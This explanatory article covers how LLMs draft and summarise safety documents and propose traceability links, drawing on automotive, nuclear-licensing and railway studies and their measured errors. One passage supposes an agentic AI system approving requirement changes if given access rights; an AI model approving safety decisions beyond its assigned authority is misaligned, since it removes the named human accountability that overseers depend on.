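# AI in Safety and Security Engineering: What It Can Draft and What a Named Person Must Decide

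## What safety and security engineers produce, and who signs it

Safety engineers work out how a product could hurt people and reduce the chance that it does. Security engineers deal with harm that somebody causes on purpose by attacking the product or its data. Both must also convince others, such as a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor, that they did the work properly. They do this with documents: descriptions of the system, lists of what could go wrong, requirements, test reports and an argument that the product is safe enough to use. Engineers call each of these documents or records an artefact, or a work product.

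Engineers produce the artefacts in a fixed order called the safety lifecycle. IEC 61508, the basic standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, divides it into sixteen phases, from the first concept to disposal. Many industries have their own standards. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, lists ISO 26262 for road vehicles, DO-178C for aircraft software and IEC 61511 for process plants, among others. The vocabulary differs, but the sequence is roughly the same: describe the system, find hazards, rate the risk, write requirements, design, test, argue that the result is safe, approve its release and monitor it in use. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Risk combines the probability and severity of that harm.

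### The motor controller of an electric car

In an electric car, a sensor measures how far the driver has pressed the accelerator pedal and sends a signal to a computer called the powertrain control module. This module calculates how much torque (turning force) the driver wants, reconciles that with torque requests from other systems, such as cruise control and stability control, and sends one torque command to a second computer, the inverter controller. The inverter controller calculates the electric current needed to produce this torque and switches the transistors that feed the motor. It uses readings from current and motor position sensors to correct its output. The inverter controller and its power electronics are commonly called the motor controller.

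*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020) describes this chain for the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, and takes it through the concept phase of ISO 26262. The hazard at the top of its list is drive torque that nobody requested. A fault can cause it, such as a short circuit in a connector or a corrupted parameter in the software. A person who gains access to the car's internal network can produce the same effect at the wheels by sending a forged torque command.

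After a crash, it can be hard to tell whether the car accelerated because of a fault or because the driver pressed the wrong pedal, since the result is much the same. InsideEVs (2026) reported that NHTSA had closed a 2023 petition about unintended acceleration in Teslas. In the handful of crashes possibly linked to the complaint, vehicle logs showed that the cars had followed the driver's inputs.

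### From description to release

The first artefact is the system definition, in which engineers draw the system's boundary, list what the system does and state the assumptions that every later artefact will rely on. Becker and colleagues put everything from the pedal to the motor's power supply inside the boundary, and left the brakes, the battery and driver error outside. They also assumed that other vehicle systems send correct torque requests.

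To find hazards, they applied seven guidewords, such as "more than intended" and "loss of function", to each of the system's 19 functions and identified 132 possible malfunctions. They used another method to examine 13 commands that the controllers issue, looking for circumstances in which giving or withholding each one would be dangerous, and found 95 unsafe control actions. They merged the results into seven vehicle-level hazards.

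To rate the risk, analysts place each hazard in concrete driving situations (69 in this study) and judge how bad a crash would be, how often the situation occurs and whether the driver could still avoid harm. The resulting document, the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), gives each hazard a grade that sets how strict the rest of development must be. Uncontrolled propulsion received the strictest grade, D. The analysts disagreed about the grade for two of the seven hazards because they had no objective data to settle it.

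Becker and colleagues then turned each hazard into a safety goal and derived 202 example requirements. One requires the powertrain module to detect any single hardware fault that could violate a safety goal, and to reach a safe state before the fault can do harm. The safety goal for unrequested torque limits the size and duration of unwanted acceleration, but both values are left "to be determined", which is reasonable for a generic study. At a carmaker, somebody has to set these limits, which determine how much unwanted acceleration a driver may have to cope with.

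The study stops there, before any real design exists. Eclipse S-CORE, an open-source project that develops a software platform for cars, is a useful public source for the later steps because it publishes its working rules. Several of these rules are still drafts, and the project acknowledges in its *Platform Safety Plan* that its organisation is not yet mature. The rules are better evidence of how engineers intend to divide the work than of how well that division works under pressure.

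In the design step, engineers produce an architecture and analyse it for failures, including single causes that could disable two protections at once. In the test step, they write a verification report. According to Eclipse S-CORE's *Workproducts*, this report lists each requirement with the test that checks it and the result. Such a recorded connection is called a traceability link. The safety case then uses all the earlier artefacts as evidence in one structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each document must name an author and an approver.

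In a separate release step, a module's lead developer writes the release notes, which list known bugs and state that none of them violates a safety requirement. Under Eclipse S-CORE's *Concept Description* for releases, a circle of project leads approves the notes and releases the product. According to Eclipse S-CORE's *Roles*, the safety manager approves the safety analyses and may refuse to approve an artefact, but can only recommend a release. An external auditor decides whether the project passes its safety audit.

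### What an adversary changes

Engineers can estimate how often a part fails, and for a first analysis they can often leave out cases where several things fail together. Becker and colleagues, for example, left out multiple failures and wrong torque requests from other systems. An attacker will look for exactly those cases. An attack, unlike a fault, can also be timed for when the car is on a motorway.

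Ordinary protections are also less effective against an attacker. The study recommends checksums and similar techniques for messages inside the car. A checksum is a number computed from the message, and if the message is accidentally corrupted, the two no longer match. But somebody who forges a message can compute the right checksum for it. To reject the forgery, the inverter controller needs proof of who sent the command, such as a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Becker and colleagues required a mechanism against unauthorised access to the torque command path, and a safe state with a red warning light if somebody gets through, but they did not analyse who would attack or by what route.

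Security engineers follow a parallel series of steps. In Eclipse S-CORE's draft *Platform Security Plan*, the system description covers assets, meaning things worth attacking, as well as boundaries. In the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the counterpart of the HARA, engineers list threats and judge how feasible each attack is and how much damage it would do. Security goals and requirements follow, then a signed checklist before release.

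Safety and security work differ most after release. An unchanged car can become insecure overnight because a researcher has found a new flaw in a software library it uses. Eclipse S-CORE's *Platform Vulnerability Management Plan* therefore treats monitoring as continuous, in line with ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles.

The table shows the steps side by side, with the roles that Eclipse S-CORE assigns to them. The project builds software for an assumed vehicle, so the carmaker that uses the software is responsible for the vehicle-level hazard work. "Code owners" are the people who must approve any change to a given part of the project's files.

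| Step | Safety artefact | Who approves it | Security artefact | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the system | System definition | Carmaker | Item definition, data-flow diagrams | Security manager or engineer; contributors for the diagrams |
| Find hazards | Hazard list | Carmaker | Threat list in the TARA | Security engineer |
| Rate risk | HARA | Carmaker | Feasibility and impact ratings in the TARA | Security engineer |
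| Write requirements | Safety goals, safety requirements | Carmaker for the goals; code owners for software requirements | Security goals and requirements | Security manager |
| Design | Architecture, safety analyses | Code owners; safety manager for the analyses | Security concepts | Contributors with security manager or engineer |
| Test | Verification report | Code owners | Code scans, fuzz tests (bombarding software with malformed input) | Contributors |
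| Argue safety | Safety package, safety case | Safety manager for the package; external auditor for the audit | Security package | Security manager |
| Approve release | Release notes | Project leads | Signed checklist | Contributors and security manager |
| Monitor in use | Anomaly reports | Safety manager | Vulnerability records, patch decisions | Security manager with contributors |

The security side gets less outside scrutiny than its symmetry with the safety side suggests. Eclipse S-CORE's *Security Management Workflows* says the project has left out the external security audit and the formal security reviews for now, pending discussion.

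### What a large language model does

Developers train a large language model (LLM) on a very large body of text until it can predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. When an engineer gives it the description of the motor controller and asks for hazards, it generates a list by the same kind of prediction. The list may well be good, since the training text includes textbooks and analyses of similar systems, but polished wording is no evidence that it is. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a chapter of the agency's software handbook, warns that generative models produce fluent output that may be wrong. The model has no information about this particular car except what somebody put into the prompt or a connected program fetched.

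Some AI systems can take actions as well as produce text. NASA defines an agentic system as one that plans, uses tools and takes actions within the authority it has. Such a system could run the tests, edit the requirements file and, if somebody gave it the access rights, approve the change. People prevent it from approving changes by making and enforcing a rule against it. The IET guide gives the example of an AI assistant with an automated approval function, which may have to leave safety-related activities to human oversight. In all these uses, the AI is a tool for the engineers, and the car itself need not contain any AI.

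One practical reason engineers want AI's help is the amount of material they have to compare. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) are building an AI reviewer for software requirements at the chipmaker NVIDIA. In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, they count thousands of artefacts in a product's lifecycle and tens of millions of pairs that somebody might have to compare, which they estimate would take tens of thousands of engineering days. The arithmetic is right, since 6,500 artefacts make about 21 million pairs. The total is an upper bound because most pairs are unrelated, but even a small fraction would be more than a team can read.

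### Drafting, recommending, deciding and accepting risk

To draft is to produce text that has no effect until somebody adopts it, such as a list of ways in which the pedal sensor could fail. To recommend is to put forward one option and leave the choice to someone else. The safety manager at Eclipse S-CORE makes this kind of recommendation about a release. Di Miscio and Saracino want their tool to do no more than recommend when it grades the text of a requirement, and to leave the decision to a human. To decide is to bind the project, for example by approving a requirement, rejecting a safety analysis or failing the project in an audit.

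Some chance of unrequested torque remains after all the protective measures. An authorised person accepts this risk by agreeing that drivers and pedestrians may be exposed to it, though they have no part in the decision. A test may still reveal a poor design decision, but after risk acceptance the next check comes when the vehicle is in use on the road.

Drafting an analysis and accepting a risk can be part of the same assigned task. In the draft Eclipse S-CORE security plan, one table row assigns the TARA to the security engineer, who must list threats, analyse them and decide whether to mitigate, transfer, accept or avoid each one. When one experienced engineer does all of this, nobody may notice where drafting ends and deciding begins. When an LLM fills in the table, "accept" looks like any other entry, although it represents a decision to accept risk.

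Doing a task is also different from being accountable for it, which means answering for the result and bearing the consequences. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP02. Safety Committee*, the chair of a project's safety committee should hold formally delegated responsibility for safety, and a letter of delegation states how far it extends. Other people do most of the analysis, but the committee should not make safety decisions unless the person holding that delegation is present.

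Eclipse S-CORE takes this separation further. Anyone may contribute, and the project calls a contributor's competence in safety "irrelevant" because only elected committers can merge contributions into the product. The committers answer for what they merge, and digital signatures establish who they are. By this reasoning, an LLM could contribute too, and the committers would still be accountable. That reasoning depends on committers examining what they merge, and someone who signs off 200 fluent requirements in an afternoon may not have done so.

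At every step in the lifecycle, it therefore matters when a draft becomes a judgement. Eclipse S-CORE's *Workflows* places that point late. The project wants to automate the collection of the safety package as far as possible, and keeps the final safety argument out of that package. In the motor controller, the point may come much earlier, because the first artefact contains a one-sentence assumption that other systems send correct torque requests. If an LLM drafts that sentence and no engineer questions it, the safety analysis will omit the forged message without anyone having decided to leave it out.

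## Drafting and summarising safety documents

Toolmakers use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to give an LLM the details of a particular plant or car. A program fetches passages from the project's own documents, and the LLM writes from them. The best public evidence on RAG for safety documents comes from US nuclear licensing, where government laboratories have tried it and published many of the errors.

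A company that wants to build a commercial reactor in the United States must convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in writing that the design is safe. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that NRC staff spent over 250,000 hours on one application from the company NuScale and evaluated about two million pages. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) reports that the NuScale case took seven years and cost $500 million. A presidential order of May 2025 gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application.

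### From source document to cited sentence

Idaho National Laboratory built one such tool to draft the safety analysis report for the AGN-201M, a small research reactor at Idaho State University. *From Data to Evidence* (Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, 2026) describes the tool in enough detail to follow each step.

A program first splits the source documents into chunks, which are passages short enough to fetch one at a time. Many tools cut at a fixed length, but Mandelli and colleagues cut at headings so that a paragraph about coolant flow stays whole. They also store tables and figure captions as separate chunks. Each chunk includes a record of its document, page and section.

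A second model then converts every chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "primary coolant pressure" can then find a passage on "reactor coolant system operating conditions", although the two share only one word. Embeddings are less reliable for exact strings such as the number of a regulation, so the program also runs an ordinary keyword search. It merges the two result lists with this formula:

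score = 1.5 / (60 + k + 1) + 1 / (60 + m + 1)

Here k is the chunk's position in the keyword list and m its position in the list ranked by meaning. If positions count from zero, a chunk at position 9 in both lists scores 2.5/70, or 0.036. A chunk that tops the keyword list but is missing from the other list scores 1.5/61, or 0.025. The formula therefore favours chunks that both searches find.

Before the LLM writes anything, the program compares the retrieved chunks with the topics the NRC's guide requires for the section and warns the analyst about topics with no evidence. The LLM then receives the best chunks and its instructions. It must cite a chunk for every factual claim and insert a visible marker wherever the evidence does not cover a required topic.

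In the final review step, the program compares each sentence of the draft with the retrieved chunks and flags any sentence that resembles none of them. A second LLM can then judge whether the evidence supports the flagged sentences. Other tools divide the work among several LLM agents. In the Microsoft tool that Idaho tested separately, one agent coordinates, one searches the sources, one writes in several passes and one reviews.

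The similarity check is good at catching sentences about subjects that no source covers, but much worse at catching a wrong word in an otherwise faithful sentence, since "the reactor uses highly enriched uranium" closely resembles "the reactor uses low-enriched uranium". The second LLM receives only the sentences that the check flags.

### One chapter with GPT-4o

In the Microsoft trial, reported in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) generated the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. That chapter describes the plant and site and gives an overview of the safety case. The site was a real test building in Idaho for reactors of up to 20 megawatts of heat, but the reactor was hypothetical, a generic high-temperature gas reactor.

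Nuclear safety analysts reviewed the chapter and called it incomplete but a usable start. They estimated that it would save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. This was their opinion after reading a draft, and nobody timed the work of finishing it. The chapter was also descriptive, whereas much of the work in a safety analysis goes into hazards and accidents.

The 2025 plan for the trial had already projected savings of "as much as 50%". It also proposed two harder tests: a section-by-section comparison with a document the Department of Energy had approved, and a mock review by department staff. The team used a newer template with a different structure, so it did not make the comparison, and the case study reports no mock review.

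The analysts found that the draft described boric acid control and emergency core cooling. In many water-cooled reactors, operators dissolve boric acid in the coolant to absorb neutrons, and emergency systems inject water if the core loses its coolant. The safety argument for the generic gas reactor relies on neither, so a reader who trusted the draft would count two protections that the plant does not have. The draft also gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, thirty times what the building can host, and discussed hydrogen production, which was unrelated to the project.

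A reader can easily miss these faults because all of the statements would be unremarkable in a document about another reactor. Other faults were easier to see. The LLM agents had left parts of their conversation and first-person comments in the text. Sections repeated one another, and some summarised what such a section should contain.

The set-up was partly to blame. The embedding model could not read tables or images, which held many of the design values. The people who wrote the prompts were not safety specialists, the tool was a pre-release version, and its feature for checking the whole document did not work. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the government cloud offered nothing newer. The model's scheduled retirement date on that cloud, 31 March 2026, has now passed, and GPT-5.1 is its named replacement.

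Sinha Roy and colleagues gave two newer chatbots the same prompt for one section, on the plant's major structures, to see how much the model mattered. They scored the results from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Criterion | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
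| Traceability and citation | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 |

The design document limits leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at a stated test pressure. ChatGPT and Claude both reproduced that figure, but the Microsoft tool gave 10,500, which appears in no source. ChatGPT lost points because it left out the reactor protection system and cited whole documents, while Claude cited the relevant section for each piece of information.

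One section is a small sample, and even the perfect score needs checking. Sinha Roy and colleagues quote Claude's passage on the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when its sensors detect trouble, as an example of good technical detail. The passage describes two-out-of-four voting, in which any two of four channels can trigger a shutdown, but then lists only three channels, A, B and C. The evaluators do not comment on the mismatch. There may be a fourth channel elsewhere, or the error may come from the source document. An engineer would have to find out, because the number of channels determines how many can fail before the protection fails.

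### Chunk size and the relevance threshold

Sinha Roy and colleagues also varied the retrieval settings one at a time and compared the resulting drafts of the same section. They measured chunk size in tokens, the words and word fragments that an LLM processes.

With chunks of 300 tokens, the draft covered the reactor building in depth and neglected the other structures. At 600 tokens, it had the highest density of standards, document numbers and design values. The default of 1,200 tokens gave the broadest coverage with somewhat less precision. At 2,400 tokens, the draft repeated the section on the reactor building almost word for word.

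The relevance threshold sets how closely a chunk must match the query before the program passes it on. At 20%, the draft included many features that are common in nuclear plants, such as decontamination facilities and a secondary control centre, but had no clear basis in the project's documents. Between 60% and 80%, it followed the required outline. At 100%, it stayed close to its sources but omitted details that were in the default draft, including the wind and snow loads on the buildings.

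These impressions come from very few drafts. An LLM produces different text each time it runs, and the team repeated the runs for only one setting, the number of neighbouring chunks, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, whoever adjusts these settings affects what the safety document contains, even if that person is a software administrator who never reads it.

### Marking what is missing

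The AGN-201M tool drafted on a larger scale, going through all 53 sections that the NRC's guide requires in about 90 minutes. The LLM wrote 47 of them. The tool inserted 201 markers for missing information across 28 sections. Mandelli and colleagues regard these markers as a main benefit, because a human author who lacks a fact may write around the gap without flagging it.

The markers cover only topics that somebody has put in the section's template. One draft left out the most distinctive feature of the reactor's fuel, uranium dioxide embedded in polyethylene. Another stated that the fuel was highly enriched, when this reactor uses low-enriched uranium. In both cases the search had returned general NRC guidance on other types of reactor, so a citation would have led the reader to a real document that was not about this reactor.

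The team counted four critical factual errors. They corrected the faulty sections by changing the instructions and search hints, redrafted nine of those sections, and reported that no unsupported claims remained. They were evaluating their own system, on a reactor whose documents they had just studied.

Another safeguard depends on human judgement. An analyst can declare that a system does not apply to this reactor, and the program then prints a short statement saying so instead of using the LLM. This is meant to stop the LLM from describing emergency cooling that does not exist. Mandelli and colleagues give two accounts of how this worked for six absent systems. In one, the declarations handled all six. In the other, nobody had made the declarations before the first run, and the LLM produced unsupported text until somebody did. The declaration is an engineering decision. If an analyst makes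 it wrongly, the report will say that a system the plant does have does not apply, and will leave out its description.

### 208 pages in a day

The Department of Energy authorises some experimental reactors itself, while commercial ones need an NRC licence, which requires different documents. In a trial with the software company Everstar, the department used an AI tool to convert its safety analysis for a generic gas reactor into part of an NRC application. The tool generated 208 pages in a day. The Department of Energy (2026) says this work usually takes a team four to six weeks.

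Everstar's tool also uses RAG. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), for each stage experts wrote instruction modules that tell the model to cite its sources, map the content to the regulations and check its own output. One expert reviewed the output and found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue that engineers expect to correct.

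The comparison of one day with several weeks covers only the time taken to generate the text. The department does not say how long it takes to check 208 pages, although checking is the work it wants its experts to do more of. The verdict comes from a single reviewer and was relayed by a spokesperson for the office that promotes the technology. A rubric for grading the tool was still in development. The department's announcement also cites a recent study suggesting that the technology could halve both drafting and regulatory review. That figure matches the projection in Idaho's 2025 plan, made before anyone had drafted the chapter.

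The reviewer also reported that the tool had trouble telling a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. The operating range is the range of values the parameter takes in normal operation. The safety limit is the value beyond which a barrier that holds back radioactive material may fail. Engineers leave a margin between them to allow for inaccurate sensors, the time a shutdown takes and uncertainty in their calculations.

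Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gas reactor normally runs with its coolant at 700 to 750 °C, and analysis shows that a barrier holds up to 900 °C. If a draft gives 900 °C as the top of the operating range, it allows operators to run the plant up to the point where the barrier may fail. If it gives 750 °C as the safety limit, an ordinary fluctuation above that temperature would count as a violation. Anyone who later used the wrong figure to set alarms or analyse accidents would repeat the mistake.

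This error is harder to catch than a mention of boric acid in a gas reactor, because both temperatures are correct, both appear in the source documents, and a citation would lead to the right page. The reviewer must know what each temperature is for to notice that the draft has swapped them.

### Objections from the AI Now Institute

In a report for the AI Now Institute, a US research group, Guerra and Khlaaf reject this use of AI altogether. The latest sources they cite date from October 2025, before either of these trials had published results.

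They argue first that the proposals are based on a misunderstanding of what licensing is for. Regulators require documents because writing them forces the people who will run a plant to understand its dangers and control them. They quote a British principle that the operator must demonstrate "effective understanding and control of the hazards". A company that generates the text with AI could satisfy the regulator without gaining that understanding.

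The trials do not refute this objection, and one detail of the Idaho study supports it. Sinha Roy and colleagues count it as an advantage that a team without nuclear safety specialists produced the chapter. Guerra and Khlaaf would see that as the problem. However, specialists who spend less time on site descriptions may have more time for accident analysis, depending on how employers use the hours saved, which neither trial examined.

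Guerra and Khlaaf expect AI models to write convincing prose with subtle errors and omissions, and the experts in both trials found such errors. The statistics Guerra and Khlaaf cite are less persuasive. In an OpenAI test, GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of short factual questions correctly, but these were 2024 models answering from memory, so the result is weak evidence about newer models that work from documents. Guerra and Khlaaf also compare such scores with the 95 to 99% reliability expected of nuclear systems, but the share of questions a model answers correctly is a different quantity from the chance that a safety system works when needed.

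They also predict that careful checking would take longer than writing without AI. They cite an experiment by the research group METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools. Idaho's analysts expected the opposite for their own work. Settling the question would require timing two teams, one with AI and one without, from blank page to accepted document, and counting the errors left in each version. The AI-assisted team could be faster just because automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, leads it to check less.

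Their remaining objection is that a drafting tool needs detailed plant data, which could help an attacker or a state that wants nuclear weapons, and that somebody who tampered with the documents or the model could make an unsafe plant look safe. The Everstar trial did not test this because it used openly available documents. Idaho ran its tool inside a government cloud, which restricts access to the data but left the team with an outdated model.

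### AI on the regulator's side

The NRC also uses AI, and its January 2026 inventory, *How We Are Using AI*, lists four uses and rules out AI as a substitute for professional judgement. In FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), the agency's chief data officer, Basia Sall, says each entry covers many smaller uses, most of them still pilots. The main tool is SimplifAI, an internal chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents.

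The NRC is testing an AI "companion" for technical reviewers that compares an application with earlier ones, checks it against questions the agency has asked before and extracts the relevant parts of the existing licence. The agency has also piloted its generative AI tool on an application for a uranium enrichment plant. Its plans for 2026 include using AI in acceptance reviews, in which staff decide whether an application is complete enough to examine.

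Sall said in June that AI was shortening reviews, by months according to the headline of Graham (2026), *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. It is hard to tell how much of that is due to AI. The NRC finished its safety evaluation of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming nine months early, but it has also changed other procedures, such as reusing environmental information from one project in the review of the next.

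If applicants and the regulator both use AI, they could avoid much of their routine correspondence. Dave analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced-reactor applications and found that 95% of the exchanges between applicants and the NRC involved no blocking issue. An applicant could use AI to anticipate many of the questions in those exchanges and answer them in the first submission.

The same arrangement could weaken the review of new kinds of reactor, where review matters most. Everstar's tool had access to the NRC's public document library, and the NRC's tools compare applications with the agency's past decisions and questions. A draft based on past questions will do well when a reviewer's tool checks it against those same questions. But a new kind of reactor may have a hazard that nobody has asked about before, and neither tool would find a precedent for it.

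The two sides may also use related models. Idaho's drafting tool and SimplifAI both run on OpenAI models, and a model that writes a plausible but wrong sentence about emergency cooling may also fail to flag it in review. Engineers look for such shared causes of failure in a product's design, but nobody has yet measured how often they occur in licensing. Whatever model a tool uses, reviewers may take a lack of warnings as evidence that nothing is wrong, as *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) warns.

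A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 lets companies support a commercial application with analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors, so more applicants will have to do the kind of conversion that Everstar's tool attempted. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026), applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement and must identify differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and their own. The Idaho tools made some of their worst mistakes with such differences, carrying over features from one reactor to another.

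### What summaries leave out

Few people read an application of this size in full. Managers, committee members and many reviewers read summaries, so an error in a summary reaches people who will probably never open the original. An NRC plan lists summarising meeting transcripts among its uses for AI.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied LLM summaries of scientific research and concluded, as quoted by Guerra and Khlaaf, that many widely used models have a strong bias towards overgeneralising, which risks large-scale misreading of the findings. A summary overgeneralises when it presents a result that holds for some cases as if it held for all, usually by dropping a qualification. The study did not cover safety documents, and newer models may do better. But safety documents are at least as vulnerable, because a safety case holds only for its stated use, and a summary that drops this condition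 makes a claim the safety case does not support.

The nuclear trials add some evidence on omissions, since the Idaho chapter was an overview of longer documents. The reviewers found it wordy and too detailed in places, yet it contained few numbers and lacked critical facts about the facility. The chatbots' sentences on containment leakage show how small a dropped condition can be. Claude's version applies the leakage limit to a building that is "fully isolated", meaning its openings are closed. ChatGPT's version gives the same number and pressure without that condition, and both versions received full marks for factual correctness.

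Citations and similarity checks do little to catch omissions from a summary, because they match sentences in the draft to their sources and cannot flag a sentence that is missing. To find an omission, a reviewer has to list the original's assumptions, exclusions, limits and open questions, then check the summary for each one. An LLM can help compile that list, but it may overlook the same items again.

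Someone has to decide which items the reader of a summary does not need. A summary of the motor controller study by Becker and colleagues could report every hazard and requirement accurately but omit that the limits on unwanted acceleration have not been set. A manager who read it would have no reason to ask who will set them.

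## Linking requirements to evidence and finding gaps

The safety case for the motor controller must show that engineers tested every safety requirement. Nobody can confirm this for thousands of requirements by reading everything, so engineers record a traceability link from each requirement to the test that checks it, and another to the hazard that made the requirement necessary.

NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in the agency's software handbook, makes the project manager responsible for maintaining two-way links between requirements and hazards, design, code, tests and known defects. Engineers can follow the links forward to find requirements that nobody has built or tested, and back to find "orphans", such as code that no requirement calls for.

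Other industries have similar rules. Railway standards expect links because they support the safety case and engineers can use them to see what to recheck after a change (Mariotti, Sarti and colleagues, *LLM-based Coverage Analysis of Tests and Requirements*). Makers of medical devices must link each risk control to requirements and test evidence (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026, *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*). ASPICE, a process standard for car software, also requires each link to make sense (Hippargi, Kamsties and Naumann, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs in Traceability Maintenance*).

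Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *TVR*, found that about 10% of the 2,132 links engineers had made by hand in one automotive project were invalid. Some had been wrong from the start, and others had become wrong when somebody changed a requirement without updating the link. The company was already spending several weeks a year checking links.

### How a tool proposes links

Most tools first use embeddings, as the drafting tools do, to calculate how similar each requirement is to each test. Similarity alone is a poor guide because two requirements can describe the same screen in nearly the same words but specify different things. They therefore use similarity only to pick a few candidate tests for each requirement. An LLM then reads each pair and judges whether the link is real.

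*Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (Huang, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of this type that links high-level requirements to detailed ones, some of which are images such as diagrams and tables. For each high-level requirement, the tool retrieves the four most similar texts and the four most similar images. For each pair, the LLM generates a short rationale, a yes-or-no answer on whether to link the two, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The tool can then discard every link below a chosen score.

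The retrieval step limits everything after it, because the LLM assesses only the pairs that the program retrieves. On the data that Huang and colleagues used to tune their tool, retrieval found only 49% of the true links, so the tool would have missed the rest even if the LLM had judged every retrieved pair correctly.

### Precision, recall and an illustrative project

Two measures describe how well such a tool works. Precision is the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall is the share of true links that the tool finds:

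precision = correct proposed links / all proposed links

recall = correct proposed links / all true links

A hypothetical project has 2,000 requirements, 5,000 tests and 6,000 true links between them. The tool has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.60.

| Quantity (illustrative) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 2,000 × 5,000 | 10,000,000 |
| True links found | 0.90 × 6,000 | 5,400 |
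| Links proposed | 5,400 / 0.60 | 9,000 |
| False links proposed | 9,000 − 5,400 | 3,600 |
| True links missed | 6,000 − 5,400 | 600 |

Accuracy, the share of all pairs that the tool classifies correctly, is almost useless here because nearly every possible pair is unrelated. This tool's accuracy is 99.96%, but a program that proposed no links would reach 99.94%.

The 3,600 false links and the 600 missed ones do different kinds of damage. Suppose nobody has written a test for the requirement that limits unrequested torque. If the tool links that requirement to a test of the cruise control display, the requirement appears tested, and nobody has a reason to look further. If instead the requirement has one test and the tool misses the link to it, the requirement appears untested, and an engineer spends some time investigating, finding the test and adding the link.

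The 3,600 false links average 1.8 for each of the 2,000 requirements. If they fall at random, the chance that a given requirement receives none is e^−1.8, or about 17%. About 83 of every 100 untested requirements would therefore appear to have a test. False alarms would be much rarer, since a requirement with three tests looks untested only if the tool misses all three and adds no false link. Real errors cluster, so the actual figures would differ, but a project that accepted all 9,000 proposals unread would miss most of its gaps.

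Engineers can avoid this by checking each proposal before accepting it. Checking 9,000 proposals at two minutes each would take 300 hours, which is a lot of work but far less than comparing ten million pairs.

A missed link becomes the more dangerous error when engineers use links to plan changes. If somebody changes the torque limit and the link to its test is missing, the old test may stay in use and keep passing against the old limit. Researchers often favour recall for reasons like this. *TraceLLM* (2026), for example, emphasises a score that weights recall above precision, because missing a true link can have serious consequences. The paper acknowledges that this may not suit users with little tolerance for incorrect links, and concludes that people must still validate the results.

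Whether a tool should aim for high recall also depends on what it looks for. Di Miscio and Saracino recommend high recall for their AI reviewer at NVIDIA and accept the extra false alarms. Their tool looks for defects, so a false positive is an unnecessary warning. Applying their advice to a tool that proposes links between requirements and evidence would produce more false links, which hide gaps by making requirements appear to have evidence they lack.

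### Results on industrial data

Published results vary widely. The table covers four studies that tested LLMs on data from companies, including one study that tried two prompts. The railway figures are calculated from the counts that Mariotti and colleagues published for one project, summed over three runs with each prompt.

| Study | Links between | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hippargi and colleagues | 21 system and 24 software requirements for a parking sensor chip | 1.00 | 0.97 |
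| Niu and colleagues | Stakeholder and system requirements for vehicle fault codes | 0.86 | Not measured |
| Mariotti and colleagues, short prompt | 66 railway requirements and 34 tests | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Mariotti and colleagues, prompt with definitions and examples | The same | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Huang and colleagues | High-level and detailed requirements, with images | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Hippargi and colleagues got the near-perfect result on a very small set of requirements. They chose simple ones because the company could not release harder ones. The set was small enough for ChatGPT to read all at once, so it needed no retrieval step.

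Mariotti and colleagues, who work for the train maker Alstom, asked an LLM about all 2,244 possible pairs. They report an accuracy of about 91%, slightly below the 92% that answering "no" to every pair would have given. They regard precision and recall as irrelevant because so many pairs are unrelated, but that is the best reason to use those measures. The tool missed about 60% of the true links. The paper's figure of about 5% for missed links is a share of all pairs.

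Adding definitions and examples to the prompt led the LLM to find more of the true links, but also to propose over four times as many false ones. Results also varied across the five projects tested, with recall from 0.37 to 0.76 and precision from 0.25 to 0.80, again calculated from the study's counts. A company therefore cannot assume that a tool that worked on its last project will work on the next. Some of the "false" links may be real, because the LLM's links were compared with tables that engineers had drawn up and validated in past projects, and such tables can omit links.

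Huang and colleagues had a harder task because 110 of the 171 true links in their test data involved an image. Their tool found 49 links, while a text-only tool found 17. They ran an open-weight model with 31 billion parameters on their own hardware because the requirements were confidential. The result therefore shows what a company may get if it cannot send its documents to an outside service, but it is weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

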